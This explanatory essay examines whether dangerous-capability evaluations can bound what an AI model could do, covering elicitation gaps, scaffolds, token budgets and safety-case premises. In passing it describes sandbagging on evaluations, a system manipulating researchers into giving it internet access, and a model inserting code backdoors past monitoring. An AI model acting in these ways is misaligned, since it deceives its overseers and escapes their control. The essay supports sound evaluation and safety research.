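# Can an evaluation set an upper bound on what an AI model could do?

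## What does it mean to say that a model cannot do something?

A large language model, the kind of AI model behind ChatGPT and Claude, consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them to continue a piece of text. Developers produce the weights by training on enormous collections of text, without specifying beforehand what the finished model will be able to do. They find out afterwards by giving it tasks and scoring the results. A dangerous-capability evaluation uses tasks that would help somebody make a pathogen or break into a power company's network, or would let an AI system escape its operators' control. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), a paper on regulating models by the amount of computing used to train them, dates the first publication on these evaluations to 2023.

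Developers and regulators rely on these tests to decide whether a model can be released, to whom, and with which safeguards. They often want to conclude that the model can't do something dangerous, which would mean the safeguards against it can be light. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicts that the first safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe) will rely on such claims, for example that a system does not cross any of a list of capability thresholds. Ruling out a capability means concluding from evidence that a model does not have it at a stated level. The claim has to include the level, because "the model cannot hack" has no definite meaning until someone specifies which targets and how often.

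A test records whether a model succeeded on certain tasks under one set-up. Getting from "did not" to "cannot" takes further premises, and people in the field disagree about whether that step is part of the test. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) defines a capability evaluation as a measure of whether, and to what degree, a model can solve a specific task. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, requires much more of a capability evaluation. It has to yield a number that the model's score on some measure of risk will not exceed in a particular deployment. Many tests meet the first definition but fall far short of the second. *Position* (2025), which calls for a theory of capability behind AI testing, attributes many failures of evaluation to this sort of vagueness, since testers treat scores as measurements of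 capability without specifying what "capability" means.

### The model, the system and the person using it

Most people use a model as part of an AI system, which also includes the standing instructions that the developer puts before every conversation (the system prompt), any database the model looks things up in, and so on. In *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, a 2023 report from the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues argue that auditors should therefore examine systems. In their example, a model has no skill at cyberattacks on its own, but the system may have that skill if its system prompt contains the documentation for a piece of attack software. This can happen without any change to the model's weights, because language models can learn a task from the text they are given.

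A system also has affordances, which are resources or opportunities for acting that are available to it, such as internet access or a code interpreter that runs the programs it writes. Whoever deploys the system grants or withholds them.

The user's means, or what a person can do to or with the model, are a separate matter. Someone who has the weights or access to a training service can fine-tune the model, which means training the finished model further on a smaller set of examples or rewards. Someone who can program can write a scaffold, which is software around the model that lets it plan, call tools, keep notes, retry or work with copies of itself. Anyone with money can pay for more attempts or more inference compute, which is the computing used while a model works on a task. Testers often measure inference compute in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes.

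Affordances are what a system can use while it runs, whereas fine-tuning is something a person does to the model beforehand. An operator can cut the internet connection of a system on its own servers, but can't control what a stranger does with downloaded weights. METR (2024), an organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own, counts fine-tuning among the threats when a developer publishes the weights, a thief takes them, or lab employees can modify the model. If the weights are secured, an evaluation may be able to leave out fine-tuning. Even then, METR finds it hard to set an upper bound on what a large number of users might achieve with clever prompting and tooling.

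Scaffolds are hard to classify, and researchers treat them differently. Sharkey and colleagues count the prompts inside a scaffold as part of the system, but say that the program passing one model's output to another affects the system's affordances. Redwood Research groups scaffolding with fine-tuning, as something a human adversary does to a model. In *What Lies Beyond Perception*, Mahran (2026) allows the agent under study to be either the bare model or the whole deployed system. In the first case, a scaffold or a tool's reply is another input to the agent, while fine-tuning produces a different agent. In the second, a new scaffold also produces a different agent.

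The *Safety & Security Chapter* of the EU's 2025 Code of Practice, a voluntary way for developers of the most advanced models to comply with the AI Act, expressly applies to models and not to systems. Yet its signatories accept that a risk assessment should include the software a model may be integrated into and the computing available at inference time, as far as these are reasonably foreseeable. Each of these choices is defensible, but "the model cannot do X" may be true under one and false under another, so two evaluators could report opposite results about the same weights without either being mistaken.

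### Ability and inclination

A model that refuses a request may still be able to carry it out. Its capabilities are what it could do, and its propensities are what it tends to do. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, which usually refused requests for harmful content but produced it once a user had "jailbroken" the model, that is, found a prompt that got round the refusal. According to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, the Code also separates the two, requiring companies to consider a model's capabilities, propensities (such as a tendency to hallucinate) and affordances (such as access to tools) as distinct sources of risk.

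An evaluator who wants to measure capability therefore has to remove the effect of the model's inclinations. To prevent refusals, evaluators usually test a helpful-only model, a version trained to follow instructions but not to refuse. Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on an evaluation, is harder to deal with because a model that follows every ordinary instruction could still hold back on the few tasks that matter.

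Elicitation is the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can on a task. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists the EU Code's examples of elicitation measures, including extra computing at test time, scaffolding, tools, fine-tuning and prompt engineering. The elicitation gap is the difference that remains, after this work, between the performance measured in a test and the best the same model could have achieved.

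### Absolute, contextual and reachable capabilities

With inclination out of the way, "can" still depends on circumstances. A prisoner who can swim cannot swim in his cell. Sharkey and colleagues have a vocabulary for this, in which each term refers to a set of behaviours that a system could exhibit:

- Absolute capabilities are what the system could do given any hypothetical set of affordances. A trained model that sits in cold storage, loaded on no computer, is absolutely capable of acting as a chatbot, though somebody would have to load and run it first.
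- Contextual capabilities are what the system could do right now, with the affordances it has. A system may be absolutely capable of browsing the web, but without an internet connection it is not contextually capable of it.
- Reachable capabilities are the contextual ones plus whatever the system could do with further affordances that it could obtain from where it stands. The example is GPT-4, which might be unable to add two six-digit numbers. If it can browse the web, it can go to an online calculator and come back with the sum.

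A system's contextual capabilities are a subset of its reachable capabilities, which are a subset of its absolute capabilities. Giving the system more affordances expands its contextual and reachable capabilities but doesn't change its absolute ones. Training can expand a model's absolute capabilities while its contextual ones stay the same. For example, while a model is being trained on a fixed body of text, all it can do in context is predict the next piece of that text, but its absolute capabilities may be growing fast.

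The calculator is harmless, but Sharkey and colleagues describe a more worrying case with the same structure. Suppose a system's only link to the world is a terminal through which researchers talk to it. Its contextual capabilities are small. But if it is good enough at manipulation, it might talk the researchers into giving it internet access. In that case, much of what can be done online was within its reach from the start.

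A tester who disconnects a system and sees it fail a task has learnt about its contextual capabilities, meaning what it can do in that isolated setting. That may be enough if the system will be deployed in the same setting. If the product will have a browser, the tester needs to know what the system can reach through it. If the weights might leak, or the developer plans to publish them, strangers will choose the system's affordances, so the tester needs to know something close to its absolute capabilities.

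### What it is to have a capability

Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, approach the question from philosophy, which has a large literature on the word "can". They identify a language model with the mathematical function at its core and treat nearly everything else (the prompting strategy, the sampling method, the scaffold) as background conditions of the test. They compare the model to a man who can tell Ming vases from forgeries, and who still has that skill even though he may get them wrong in a badly lit room.

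Harding and Sharadin take most practitioners to hold implicitly what they call the orthodox analysis, on which a model is able to do something if and only if there is some set of background conditions in which it reliably does it across a range of suitable questions. Because "some set" is enough, failing in poor conditions, such as bad lighting, doesn't show inability. "Reliably" excludes flukes. To show why this is needed, Harding and Sharadin invent a model, UNIFORM, that ignores its input and picks every token uniformly at random. UNIFORM has a non-zero chance of producing any text, including a correct proof of any provable theorem, but it would be silly to say that it can prove theorems.

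In their view reliability is not enough either, because a model can be repeatedly right by coincidence. UNIFORM might have a very lucky run. The problem is arguably worse because they count the random seed (the number that determines a sampler's random choices) among the background conditions. For a short enough list of questions, there may well be a seed under which UNIFORM answers every one correctly, and the orthodox analysis would then imply that it has the ability. Coincidence doesn't always involve luck. If a user instructs a model to output 57 whatever the question, and then asks for 23 + 34, the model gives the right answer without doing the addition. A more common example is a model that has memorised a benchmark's answers from its training data.

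Their own proposal adds a condition about trying. Roughly, a model has a capability to do X just when it would reliably succeed at X if it "tried". More precisely, there is some set of background conditions in which, reliably, if the model's output is best explained by its being directed at X, then the model succeeds at X. They put "tried" in scare quotes because they do not want to ascribe intentions to language models, and they offer a behavioural test instead. The output should change when the question changes in a way that matters to the task, and stay the same when only the wording changes. If the task is to add 23 and 34, the answer should change when 24 replaces 23, but not when the question asks for "the sum of 23 and 34". The model ordered to say 57 still says 57 when 24 replaces 23, so it was not adding.

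Distinguishing a failed attempt from no attempt is useful for assessing claims that a model cannot do something. In the protocol that Harding and Sharadin recommend, evaluators discard outputs that were not directed at the task and judge the model on the rest. They think that safety training mostly changes how often a model attempts a harmful task and, for most capabilities, doesn't change how often its attempts succeed. If so, a hundred refusals count as non-attempts and provide almost no evidence of inability. However, evaluators following the protocol test the model under several sets of background conditions and conclude that it is unable if it doesn't reliably succeed under any of them, so their conclusion extends to conditions they haven't tested.

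The worry about coincidence can matter less when deciding whether to release a model. A person can follow a recipe for a nerve agent whether the model worked it out or recited it. Harding and Sharadin allow for this with abilities specific to a deployment. A model that only regurgitates its training data has such an ability in any deployment where every question it gets was in that data.

### A formula for the most a model could do

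Write M for a model and t for a task. Let A be the set of affordances available, and b the budget, a limit on the user's means that covers money, time, skill, training data, attempts and inference compute. A set-up s is one complete way of putting M to work on t: the prompt, the tools, the scaffold, any fine-tuning, the number of tries. Let S(A, b) be the collection of all set-ups that A and b allow, and p(M, t, s) the probability that M completes t under set-up s. Then

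C(M, t; A, b) = the maximum of p(M, t, s) over all s in S(A, b).

In words, C is the best success rate that anyone could get from the model on that task with those affordances and that budget. (If the collection is infinite there may be no single best set-up, and "maximum" should then read "least upper bound".)

The formula settles two of the boundary disputes by convention. It counts a fine-tuned copy of M as M under a particular set-up, although both Mahran (taking the bare model as the agent) and Harding and Sharadin would call it another model. It counts scaffolds as part of the budget. Both choices are practical, because a developer who publishes M also gives the public everything people can make from M within b. The budget also partly replaces the requirement of "trying", because a user who does not know the answer cannot write it into the prompt or pick out the one lucky seed for UNIFORM.

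Suppose a task is to exploit a flaw in a given program, and a model succeeds in 4 per cent of runs with a plain prompt, 15 per cent with a code interpreter, and 22 per cent with an interpreter and a scaffold that checks its work. Leaving aside sampling error, C is at least 22 per cent. Each result is a lower bound, because the model has reached that level in at least one set-up, and the highest result is the most informative. An upper bound is a level that no set-up within the stated range would exceed. To say that C is at most 30 per cent, one needs grounds for thinking that p is at most 30 per cent for every member of S(A, b), including the untested ones. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that evaluations cannot supply such grounds. The elicitation gap in this example is C minus 22 percentage points, and nobody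 can calculate it from these results.

Widening A or b can never lower C, because C is a maximum over the available set-ups and every earlier set-up is still available. An extra tool might distract a model and lower its score in set-ups that use the tool, but the user can still choose a set-up without it.

It follows that lower and upper bounds carry over in opposite directions. If a novice with a free weekend gets a model to do something, then a funded team with a year, the same affordances and at least the novice's skills could too, so the lower bound holds for both. An upper bound for the team would also hold for the novice, but an upper bound for the novice may not hold for the team. The same goes for affordances. C with the affordances the system has now is no higher than C with those it could reach, which is no higher than C with any affordances at all.

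Let L be the success rate at which the task becomes dangerous. "M can do t" means that at least one set-up in S(A, b) has a success rate of L or more. "M cannot do t" means that every set-up has a success rate below L, which is much harder to establish by testing. For example, twenty prompts, ten scaffolds, five sets of tools and four fine-tuning recipes make 4,000 combinations. One combination that reliably succeeds is enough to show that the model can do the task, but 3,999 failures don't show that it cannot, because the remaining combination might succeed. The true range of set-ups is vastly larger, since any text can serve as a prompt.

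Safety cases do sometimes make the claim in its broadest form. In *Safety Cases* (2024), an inability argument is that AI systems are too weak to be dangerous even if their developer open-sourced them and removed all restrictions, which makes A and b about as generous as they can be. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives the example claim that a system is not capable of causing serious harm "regardless of how it is modified or used". The same example includes the statement that safety training enforces refusals across tested scenarios. This is poor support for the claim, because the claim covers every modification and not just the tested scenarios. Refusal is also a propensity, which fine-tuning might remove.

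An upper bound can also be a probabilistic claim, which is less demanding than a guarantee. A contributor to the online discussion *Why are you sure that effective “evals” can exist even in principle?* distinguishes probabilistic predictions from strict guarantees, which are close to mathematical proof that a model will not behave in some way even under future elicitation techniques. To make a probabilistic prediction, evaluators would estimate a distribution over how capable the model might be. They would treat the model differently if, say, the 95 per cent upper bound of that distribution crossed the agreed level. The claim still covers every set-up in the range, but it has a stated chance of being wrong.

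Even to set a probabilistic bound, evaluators have to use substitutes, because they cannot test everything and some tests would be too dangerous to run. One substitute is a proxy task, a safe or simplified task used in place of the dangerous one. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) describes this step as turning a high-level capability from a risk model into specific tasks that can be evaluated. Another is what Redwood Research calls a bounding adversary, a test team or test model chosen to be at least as dangerous as the people or model it stands in for. For instance, a red team of skilled contractors might stand in for lone terrorists.

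A safety margin is the distance a developer requires between measured performance and the danger level, to allow for what the test missed. Suppose the danger level is 50 per cent for the invented model, whose best measured score is 22 per cent. A developer who requires a margin of 20 points would clear the model, but it would be below the danger level only if the elicitation gap is smaller than 28 points.

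## How much more can be got out of a model than a first test shows?

Testers can't calculate an elicitation gap, but they can set a lower bound on it. If a second team gets a higher score from the same model on the same tasks, the first team missed at least the difference. For example, if a model scores 22 per cent on a first test and later scores 60 per cent with a better scaffold, the first test missed at least 38 points, and a safety margin of 20 points would have been too small. Researchers have published such pairs of scores for changes to prompts, tools, scaffolds and inference compute, all of which a user can make without altering the weights.

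### Prompts and tools

Meta's *CYBERSECEVAL 2* (2024) is a set of security tests for language models. In one part, models had to find and exploit flaws in short artificial programs. On the buffer overflow tests (errors that let data spill past the end of a block of memory), the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, scored 0.05 out of 1. Meta concluded that language models, as they then stood, were unlikely to disrupt cyber attack or defence.

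Two months later Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero security team, ran the same tests with their own scaffold, Naptime. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.71 with one attempt and 1.00 with ten. It scored only 0.02 when they reran Meta's original prompt, so a newer version of the model can't explain the difference.

Meta gave the model the whole program and told it to answer without any reasoning. This is a severe handicap for a language model, which works through problems by writing out its reasoning. Naptime let the model reason at length and gave it a tool for reading the code, a Python interpreter for calculations and a debugger that showed what the program did with a given input. The model could take up to 16 steps, so it could notice when an attempt had nearly worked and correct it.

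More attempts with the original prompt would not have closed the gap. GPT-4 Turbo reached 0.20 with twenty attempts, but all its solutions were partial and earned half marks, so Glazunov and Brand expected the score to level off around 0.50. A tester who saw it level off there could reasonably have taken 0.50 for the model's limit, when it was half of what the model could do.

Some of the failures happened simply because the original prompt never mentioned that the model had to exploit a flaw. Glazunov and Brand at first left this out too. When they added one sentence saying so, the score of Google's smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash, with twenty attempts, rose from 0.26 to 0.72. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they did not retest with the extra sentence, barely improved with Naptime (0.21 with twenty attempts, against 0.19 with Meta's prompt). They suspect that the missing sentence held it back too, but they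 also think that a model needs a certain level of skill before it can chain several tools together. If so, the elicitation gap could be small in a weak model and much larger in its successor.

A higher score on a second test isn't always a sign of hidden capability. In another category, memory corruption, GPT-4 Turbo's score on one attempt rose from 0.16 to 0.36. Most of that gain came from more reliable detection of program crashes, which raised the score with the original prompt to 0.32 without any of Naptime's tools. Some of the problems also had an easy, unintended solution. With that removed, the model's score over twenty attempts fell from 0.76 to 0.55.

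Glazunov and Brand did not think Naptime made GPT-4 Turbo dangerous. They thought such tools still needed substantial progress before they could matter to security researchers' daily work. Meta may therefore have been right about the state of the technology in 2024, but a score of 0.05 was poor evidence for its conclusion.

### Counting gains in training compute

A rise from 0.05 to 1.00 on one benchmark is hard to compare with a rise from 30 to 38 per cent on another. In 2023 Davidson and colleagues proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. Eli and Joel, in *Forecasting future gains due to post training enhancements*, define the gain from improving a finished model as the factor by which a developer would have to multiply the training compute to get the same performance. Epoch AI's summary of the Davidson paper, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive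 retraining*, sorts such improvements into five kinds: tool use, prompting, scaffolding, choosing among several candidate solutions, and better data for fine-tuning.

Let f(F) be the score of a plain model trained with an amount of compute F, and let s be the score of that model with the enhancement. The compute-equivalent gain g is the number for which f(gF) = s. Suppose a plain model scores 40 per cent, a scaffold raises its score to 55, and a plain model would need five times the training compute to reach 55. Then g is 5. This is awkward for rules that apply only above some amount of training compute, because a model trained with a fifth of that amount would, with this scaffold, perform as well on the task as a plain model at the threshold.

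A gain measured in this unit on one task is a poor guide to the gain on another. A calculator, for example, may be worth a huge factor in arithmetic and nothing in translation. Some enhancements have no finite value in this unit, because they do what no amount of training could, as when a web browser gives a model this morning's news.

In March 2024 METR made a similar comparison, between how much OpenAI had improved GPT-4 by training it further after its initial run on text and how much METR could improve it from outside. METR used 195 fairly easy agent tasks, such as building a simple web server or answering questions with the help of a browser. The raw version of GPT-4, in a basic scaffold, succeeded on 5 per cent of them. The version that OpenAI released in June 2023, after further training to follow instructions and use tools, succeeded on 30 per cent in the same scaffold. This improvement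 was about as large as the one METR's best agent showed when GPT-4 replaced GPT-3.5 Turbo inside it.

METR then added better prompts, more tools and a reward model, a second model that scores possible actions. At each step the agent generated eight actions and took the one with the highest score. With these changes the success rate was 38 per cent, up from 30, but both figures had error bars of 6 points either way and the difference was not statistically significant. METR tentatively concluded that it is not easy to raise a model's abilities dramatically once its developer has trained it competently for agentic work, meaning long tasks in which the model acts through tools.

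METR urged caution because its tasks were not dangerous, it had only limited access for fine-tuning, and it left obvious techniques untried. It expected that performance could still be improved substantially. It also found that two popular public scaffolds, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, did noticeably worse than its own basic scaffold with the same model, so a tester who uses an off-the-shelf scaffold can lower a model's score without knowing it.

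### One model, two harnesses

The models METR tested date from 2023, and developers have since put far more effort into training for agentic work. Yet one of the largest gaps on record comes from September 2026, on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games in which the model has to discover the rules by playing. The score depends on how many levels a model completes and how few actions it needs compared with people. People who run benchmarks call the scaffold around a model a harness.

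OpenAI was puzzled by its model GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores on these games. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes much of the problem to the official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after each move, so the model had to work the game out again every time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record of play exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced old messages with a summary, which is called compaction. The score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model used a sixth as many output tokens.

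OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, then ran a similar comparison. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two headline scores for the model on the same non-public games. The model scored 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness, in which it carries forward only the notes it writes. It scored 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves its hidden reasoning and uses compaction.

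The headline scores also differ in reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts. The full results allow a comparison at equal effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

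Switching from the Standard harness to the Provider Adapter harness raises GPT-6 Astra's score by 36 points at maximum reasoning effort and by 80 points at low effort. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the model scores 34 points higher with no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter harness than with maximum effort in the Standard one. At high effort, the Provider Adapter run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with about $41,000 for the Standard run. An evaluator who had only the Standard harness and tried to elicit more by raising the effort would have got no further than 62.7 per cent. More effort did not always raise the score, since "none" did twice as well as "low" in the Standard harness.

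ARC Prize keeps both harnesses because they serve different purposes. The Standard harness gives every developer's model the same minimal interface, so models can be compared fairly. It is less suitable for finding out what people can get from a model, because OpenAI offers its customers retained reasoning and compaction and recommends using both. According to TNW, many news reports, including its own, mixed scores from the two harnesses by comparing GPT-6 Astra's 99.9 per cent with the 7.8 per cent that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored in the Standard harness. GPT-6 Astra's comparable score was 62.7 per cent.

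### How the token budget changes the result

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, and a company called Irregular ran cyber tasks with much larger token budgets than testers had usually allowed. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models solved about 8 per cent of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens per attempt. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate.

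A rule of this kind has the form p(T) = a + b log₂ T, where p(T) is the success rate with T tokens, a is a constant and b is the gain per doubling of tokens. In AISI's illustration, a model succeeds 5 per cent of the time with 2 million tokens and 30 per cent with 50 million. That increase is about 4.6 doublings, so b is about 5.4 points. Another 25 points would require another 25-fold increase, to 1.25 billion tokens. AISI's most expensive runs at the 50-million limit cost just under $60, and 25 times that is about $1,500. This would be expensive for a test suite with hundreds of runs, but a criminal with one target could afford it. The gains must eventually shrink because success rates cannot exceed 100 per cent, but the formula doesn't show at what point.

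This is partly because long tasks take many steps. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that the tokens an agent needs for a task rise with the time a skilled human would need, both on AISI's cyber tasks and on METR's software tasks. A fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and the tester may mistake an unfinished run for an inability. AISI estimates how long a task can be, in human working time, for a model to succeed 80 per cent of the time. For the best current models, increasing the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised this estimate from roughly 2 hours to 14.

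AISI's best-known long task is The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports the first complete solution. With 100 million tokens per attempt, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, and it was still making progress when the tokens ran out. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later checkpoint (saved version) of the same model finished in 6 of 10 attempts.

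Whether the curves ever flatten is the important question for an upper bound, and McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, an AISI study of seven benchmarks, checked it with an explicit definition. Write y(T) for the score reached by T tokens and B for the largest budget tested. They calculated

g = (y(B) − y(B/2)) / log₁₀ 2,

which is the slope at the end of the curve in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. They counted a curve as having reached a plateau if g was below 1. Since log₁₀ 2 is about 0.3, this means that the last doubling of the budget added less than 0.3 points.

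On The Last Ones, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens, while two had reached a plateau. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest, had probably stopped because the remaining steps were too hard for it. The newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview had levelled off at a high score that was still short of full marks. With five runs per model, one further step in one run would have added 0.6 points to the average, so a plateau here means that no run completed another step in the second half of its budget. That is decent evidence that a larger token budget with the same setup would have helped these two models little, but it comes from few runs on a single task with a simple scaffold. On AISI's shorter cyber tasks, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens.

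Outside cyber security, the gains from a larger token budget varied. The average score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, rose by about 12 points when the budget went from 1 million to 10 million tokens. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software-engineering tasks, going from 16 million to 30 million tokens added 0.3 points. Scores on HealthBench, a test of medical advice, hardly changed after 16,000 tokens. AISI suspects that extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code, and helps little where feedback is weak. Letting the models submit several answers still raised their success on HealthBench by 14 points, so the flat curve was not a ceiling. McFadyen and colleagues therefore describe their results as a conservative lower bound.

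More tokens also can't always make up for a bad plan. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) studies agents that train another model. On easier targets, the agents' results improved with more tokens, though mostly in the first half of the budget. On harder ones, the agents spent the extra tokens refining the strategy they had started with, and their scores stopped improving. This limits an unattended agent with a large budget much more than it limits a skilled user, who can suggest a different strategy.

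The newest result, from December 2026, is in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), which describes tests on a better-defended simulated network with no deliberately planted way in. With their cyber safeguards switched off, both Astra models solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73 million tokens and cost $168. A limit of 50 million tokens, generous by the standards of a year earlier, would have stopped at least half of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs before they finished.

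Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, and that it regards the results as minimum capabilities. A misconfigured router did give the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. But AISI warned that better scaffolding, bigger budgets or a human steering the agent could improve the results, so GPT-5.6 Sol's score of zero is not an upper bound on what it could do.

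### What published studies disclose

A score is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the set-up, which most academic studies don't give. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined 18,574 papers that evaluate language models in medicine, law, coding, education and science. Of the papers on models with a reasoning mode, only 21.2 per cent state in the full text whether it was on, and only 2.2 per cent do so in the abstract. Changing the reasoning setting alone moved GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 between 17.5 and 62.7 per cent in the Standard harness. Only 18.4 per cent of the full texts give the date of the test, but *Frontier Lag* estimates that about half of the abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" in general.

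Gringras and Salahshoor also show how modest handicaps could compound. If each of nine features of a set-up (such as the prompt, the tools and the scaffold) lets the model show 90 per cent of what it could do, and their effects are independent, the test captures 0.9⁹, or about 39 per cent, of what the model could do. They acknowledge that real effects are not independent, and a good scaffold can compensate for a poor prompt.

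The typical paper also tests an old model. The median gap to the best model available at the time was 10.45 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. That is 1.3 times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, which were released nine months apart in 2025. But this figure relies heavily on estimated test dates. Among the 746 papers that state the date and test a model on the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points. The audit also covers academic work in applied fields, not developers' own tests for dangerous capabilities, which may be better documented. It is mainly a reason for caution when citing the research literature on what AI cannot do.

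### Does the gap shrink as models improve?

METR's small gain in 2024 suggests the optimistic view that developers now train their models so thoroughly for agentic work that outsiders can add little. A commenter on the post *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad* doubts that the makers of commercial coding tools could get massively better results on SWE-bench, a standard set of software tasks, by improving their scaffolds. The commenter guesses that most people who know the subject would agree. If this view is right, a competent test comes close to the model's best performance, and a small safety margin is enough.

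Some of the recent evidence supports this. The extra tokens on SWE-Bench Pro barely improved performance. McFadyen and colleagues also found that newer models tend to gain less than older ones from splitting a budget over several independent attempts, because the newer models more often succeed in a single long attempt.

The ARC-AGI-3 results are hard to reconcile with the optimistic view, since GPT-6 Astra is among the most capable agents yet built and still lost 36 points or more in the wrong harness. OpenAI explains the earlier low scores by saying that it trains its models to work with their past reasoning in view. Training for agentic work may therefore make a model more dependent on its developer's own set-up. A tester who uses that set-up would find little left to gain, but one who uses a neutral harness would underestimate the model by more than before. Outside testers are most likely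 to make this error, particularly with open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. AISI did not tune its tests for such models and says that it may have slightly underestimated them, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*.

Tests with small token budgets underestimate models by a growing margin. In METR's 2024 experiments, the agents had stopped improving by 500,000 tokens, but the first model to complete The Last Ones needed at least 60 times as many. AISI finds that newer models gain more from a large budget than older ones, so a test with a limit that was adequate for one generation misses more of what the next can do.

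On familiar software tasks, an evaluator who uses the developer's own set-up and keeps adding tokens until scores stop improving has probably found most of the improvement that further scaffolding would give. There is much less reason to believe this of dangerous tasks. METR pointed out in 2024 that these may be less like the tasks developers have already optimised their models for, which would leave more room for easy improvements.

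## What must hold for a failed test to count as an upper bound?

Even after evaluators have tried every improvement they can think of and the score has stopped rising, a failing score is only a lower bound on what the model could do. To use it as an upper bound on what other people could do with the model, the evaluators have to argue that nobody in a stated group would do better at the real task than they did in the test.

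### Six premises

As before, C(M, t; A, b) is the best success rate that anyone could get from model M on task t with affordances A and budget b, and L is the rate at which the task becomes dangerous. Write t for the real task, t′ for the proxy task and s* for the evaluators' best set-up. Let p(M, t′, s*) be the model's success rate on the proxy task in that set-up when it does its best, q its rate during the test, and u the highest value of q that the results leave plausible. The evaluators can then reason as follows:

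C(M, t; A, b) ≤ C(M, t′; A, b) ≤ p(M, t′, s*) ≤ q ≤ u < L.

This argument needs six premises:

- Coverage: A and b include everything the group can use, such as tools, money, time, skill, data and other people's software. Otherwise the conclusion is about the wrong people.
- Proxy: the proxy task is no harder than the real one for anybody in the group. This gives the first inequality.
- Elicitation: the evaluators get at least as much out of the model as anybody in the group would. This gives the second.
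- Effort: the model did not hold back during the test. This gives the third.
- Trials: the evaluators ran the test often enough to be confident that q is no higher than u.
- Stability: the model, the affordances and the group's means stay as they were at the time of the test.

The conclusion can survive small failures in the inequalities if the safety margin covers all of them combined. Suppose u is 6 per cent, the real task is 5 percentage points easier than the proxy, the group can get 10 points more out of the model than the evaluators did, and the model held back 3 points. C could then be as high as 24 per cent. Extra work on one premise doesn't test the others. Thousands more trials would bring u closer to q, but they wouldn't reveal that the proxy was too hard.

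*Declare and Justify*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute paper by Barnett and Thiergart (2024), gives a strict version of the proxy premise, in which success at the proxy must be necessary for success at the dangerous task. If it is, nobody can succeed at the dangerous task more often than at the proxy. The premise would be false if some unexpected route to the dangerous result didn't require success at the proxy.

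The six premises also concern only one task. To conclude that a model cannot cause some kind of harm, evaluators have to repeat the argument for every task that would lead to that harm, so they need a complete list of those tasks. Barnett and Thiergart call this assumption of completeness "comprehensive threat modelling". According to *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, there is no agreed procedure for ensuring that such a list is complete. The same paper warns against relying on missing affordances when a system is highly autonomous, so evaluators then also have to cover the capabilities the system could reach.

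### Evaluators as stand-ins for the adversary

Joshua Clymer's Redwood Research article *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* divides a capability evaluation into four steps. His example is a model that writes code for a company and might insert backdoors, which are hidden ways into a program. The developer first specifies a risk metric, such as the number of backdoors the model inserts per month. The developer then chooses a proxy task, here a set of software problems in which the model tries to insert backdoors while the company's monitoring is running. In the elicitation step, a red team (people who play the attacker) prompts the model to carry out promising attacks. Finally, the developer extrapolates from the results to a conservative estimate of how many backdoors the model might insert in deployment.

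Clymer distinguishes two purposes of elicitation. Human-bounding elicitation sets an upper bound on what a human adversary could achieve by modifying or interacting with the model, for instance by scaffolding or fine-tuning it. Generalization-bounding elicitation sets an upper bound on how dangerous the model's own behaviour might become if inputs in deployment bring out behaviour that the test did not. Both use much the same techniques, and an evaluation often needs both.

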